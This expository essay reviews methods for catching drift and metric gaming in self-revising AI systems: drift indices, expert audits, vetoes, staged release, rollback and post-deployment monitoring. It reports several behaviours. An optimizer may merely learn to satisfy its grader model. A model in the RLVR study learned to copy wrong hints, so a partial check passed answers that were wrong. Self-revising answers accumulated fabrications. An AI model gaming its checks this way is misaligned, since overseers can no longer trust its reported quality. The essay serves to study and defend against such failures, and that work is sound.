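Several weaknesses remain. The Teacher is a language model grading text that another model wrote to get its approval. After a rejection, the optimizer may try up to three times with the earlier objections on record, so an edit that passes may only be better at satisfying the Teacher. Mechanical checks catch only the faults that somebody anticipated. The last condition also inherits every error in the labels. Deleting the tax rules improved agreement with the faulty labels, so this condition would have counted in favour of the deletion.

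Checking also accounts for most of the expense. In one run on 100 cases, the evaluation used about 45 million tokens, compared with about 15,000 for diagnosing the failures, drafting the edit and grading it. The mechanical checks cost almost nothing, so the system runs them first.

All of this evidence comes from one author's account of a private system, with models from a single family, one run per result and as few as nine cases in a set. These limits matter much more for the claim that the new gates work than for the account of the deleted rubric, because there Wahi can trace every step from the edit to the lower error.

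### Measuring the distance from the first version

Wahi's rule compares each prompt with the one before it, which can miss a slow decline. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, compare every new answer with the model's first one. Their drift index is a weighted sum of four distances:

$$0.38\,d_{\text{meaning}}+0.29\,d_{\text{distribution}}+0.21\,d_{\text{structure}}+0.12\,d_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

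The second term compares the overall spread of recent answers with the original spread. The process stops if the index exceeds 0.44. The researchers set this threshold and the weights using a trial on 18 tasks. For example, distances of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, in the order of the formula, give an index of 0.433 and would just pass. The system also checks explicit constraints, such as that code is valid or that an answer invents no facts. It lists any violation in the next prompt and stops if an answer satisfies none of its constraints.

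Qwen3-8B worked through 189 tasks under these safeguards, revising its answers for up to 20 cycles.

| Tasks (63 of each) | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Gain | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 170 |

The constraints held only where they were easy to check. Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were overconfident claims. The average drift index on the truthfulness tasks was only 0.354, so answers can break a constraint without changing much. If a travel assistant stopped asking for passport details, its answer would differ by one sentence, and an index like this would hardly change.

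Sahoo and colleagues also calculate a ratio of quality to drift. It started close to 1, fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle, and then levelled off. They suggest stopping after five to seven cycles.

The safeguards' effect is hard to judge because the researchers ran no comparison without them. They also report the share of tasks that settled within the limit as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. An index of this kind treats the first version as the standard, so it would protect that version's faults as well.

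### Expert audits of what the signals miss

Every method so far depends on somebody having the right information. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a company cannot get this information from the feedback it already has. Suppose an automatic check accepts any booking with a confirmation number. The bookings, the check's verdicts and every update to the model would be exactly the same whether all the accepted tickets were valid or a tenth of them were not, so no analysis of the training records can distinguish the two cases. Therefore, no correction computed from those records is guaranteed to reduce the invalid tickets without reducing the valid ones.

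An audit corrects the unevenness of the feedback directly, because the company pays an expert to produce evidence that would otherwise come late or never. Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The automatic check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two. Ordinary training taught the model to copy the hint. After training, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

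They then audited some of the accepted answers and added a correction that made the audited errors less likely. The probability that the check accepts an answer has two parts:

$$p_{\text{accepted}}=p_{\text{correct}}+p_{\text{wrong}}$$

The correction leaves out any change that would affect how fast $p_{\text{accepted}}$ grows, so if it lowers $p_{\text{wrong}}$, $p_{\text{correct}}$ must rise. At the end, 97.2% of answers were correct when all accepted answers were audited, and 95.2% were correct when a random quarter of them were audited.

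Auditing a quarter was enough partly because all the errors were of one kind, so each audit taught the model about the rest. It also helped that the auditor never made a mistake. Errors in a real product are more varied, and a company could rarely afford to have experts check a quarter of everything.

In a simpler simulation, the same flawed check did no harm when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, because correct answers became more common along with accepted ones. When half were wrong, the share of correct answers fell throughout. An audit before training can therefore show whether an easily measured signal is safe to use yet.

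Companies can find more failures with the same number of expert checks by directing them to cases where the ordinary signals are weakest. Suppose that in 500 of 10,000 bookings the assistant never asked for passport details, and that 100 of those tickets are invalid, along with 200 of the other 9,500. An expert who checks 100 bookings at random will find about three invalid tickets, while one who checks 100 of the 500 will find about 20 and will know what they have in common. Some checks should still be random, because the overall failure rate is 3%, not 20%, and checking only the 500 would miss new kinds of failure elsewhere.

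Expert checks aimed at difficult examples have not been shown to produce a better grader than checks of random ones. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* compared random examples with ones where the everyday grader's score was uncertain or differed from the expert's. Using the difficult examples to rewrite the grader's instructions made it no more accurate than using random ones. These audits are most useful for revealing failures, and developers still have to decide what to do about each one.

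### Vetoes, staged releases and rollback

A person with a veto can stop a revision however well it scores. If that person looks at something other than the scores, such as a sample of full conversations, feedback alone no longer decides which revisions go through. The testers who had doubts about ChatGPT's April 2025 update could only advise. OpenAI later promised to block launches on qualitative evidence, which is closer to a veto. As with Wahi's mechanical checks, approval from one source cannot cancel a rejection from another.

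A veto will sometimes stop a good revision, and it takes time. At the pace of Cursor's releases, nobody could read enough of the coding agent's work to judge each version properly. A company can reserve the veto for changes to the reward, the graders and the standing instructions, which affect everything that follows, and rely on automatic gates and audits for the rest. It could also release less often.

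Staged release and rollback limit the harm from drift but don't remove its causes. Suppose the travel assistant makes 10,000 bookings a day and a new version lowers the share of valid tickets from 97% to 92%. If every customer gets the new version for a week, about 3,500 more of them will have invalid tickets. If 1% of customers get it, about 35 will. But most of the travellers won't have reached the airport by the end of that week, so the company will notice the problem by then only if someone checks the tickets. A trial has to last until the slowest important evidence arrives, or include audits that obtain it sooner. Frozen feedback readers that abstain on unclear reactions don't solve this, because customers who don't yet know their tickets are invalid still give clear thanks.

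Rollback works only if the company has saved earlier versions of everything that changed. The shop's support agent that learned to refund late purchases stored that lesson as a remembered case, so restoring last month's model would leave the problem in place. The company would have to restore the memory and the instructions too. If the model had been retrained, the company would also have to remove the bad version's conversations from the training data and correct the reward that produced that version.

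### When the new measure fails too

Audits, gates and graders are all measures, and a system can drift toward any of them once its revisions depend on their results. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that when a measure fails, institutions should ask why it had seemed adequate and treat the failure as evidence about how they choose and use measures, as well as replacing it with a better one.

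One proposal is for regulators and auditors to regularly review whether a measure still tracks what it is supposed to. Warning signs include a sudden run of near-perfect scores, leading systems that all score about the same, and test results that improve while outcomes in use do not. Every major evaluation would have a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless someone shows that it still works. Evaluators with different incentives would apply several separate measures instead of a single overall score, because an overall score can rise while one of its parts collapses.

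Using several measures makes it harder for a bad output to score well on all of them, but only if the measures fail in different ways. Customer thanks, star ratings and repeat bookings all depend on what the customer can see, so the travel assistant could do well on all three while a fault in the airline's records went unnoticed. Adding random expert audits would help more than adding another measure of customer satisfaction.

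The essay reports no test of its proposals, and it overstates the problem in places. Gasser and colleagues hold that every metric becomes less reliable under enough pressure and that nothing prevents a model from adapting to an evaluation. But a program that checks formal proofs doesn't become less reliable in this way, and a test whose results never influence revisions puts no direct pressure on the system, which is the purpose of held-out tests. Their argument is strongest for public benchmarks and release tests, which developers see repeatedly and have strong incentives to pass.

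Some regulators already oversee AI systems after release. Gasser and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires incident reports and continued monitoring for high-risk systems. The US Food and Drug Administration asks for a plan that describes in advance how an AI-enabled medical device will change in use and how each change will be validated. Such a plan is similar to an acceptance gate agreed on before anyone has a revision to defend.

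Methods for monitoring AI systems in use are less developed than methods for testing them before release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitoring into six kinds by what is checked: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with the system, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society.

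Participants said they lacked trusted standards and that it was often unclear what to monitor. Human review was hard to scale when companies released systems quickly. Logs that would help investigators may contain private data, and companies have few established ways to share what they learn from incidents. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how well any company monitors its products. The open questions listed in NIST's announcement (2026) include how often to monitor, how monitoring relates to auditing, and how to combine automatic and human checks.

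One participant also said it was unclear what the plan was when monitoring found an anomaly. A company can decide on that plan before a release. The travel assistant's developers might decide that experts will check 400 random tickets a week, that they will restore the previous version if fewer than 380 are valid, and that the person who makes that decision is not responsible for the number of thank-yous.
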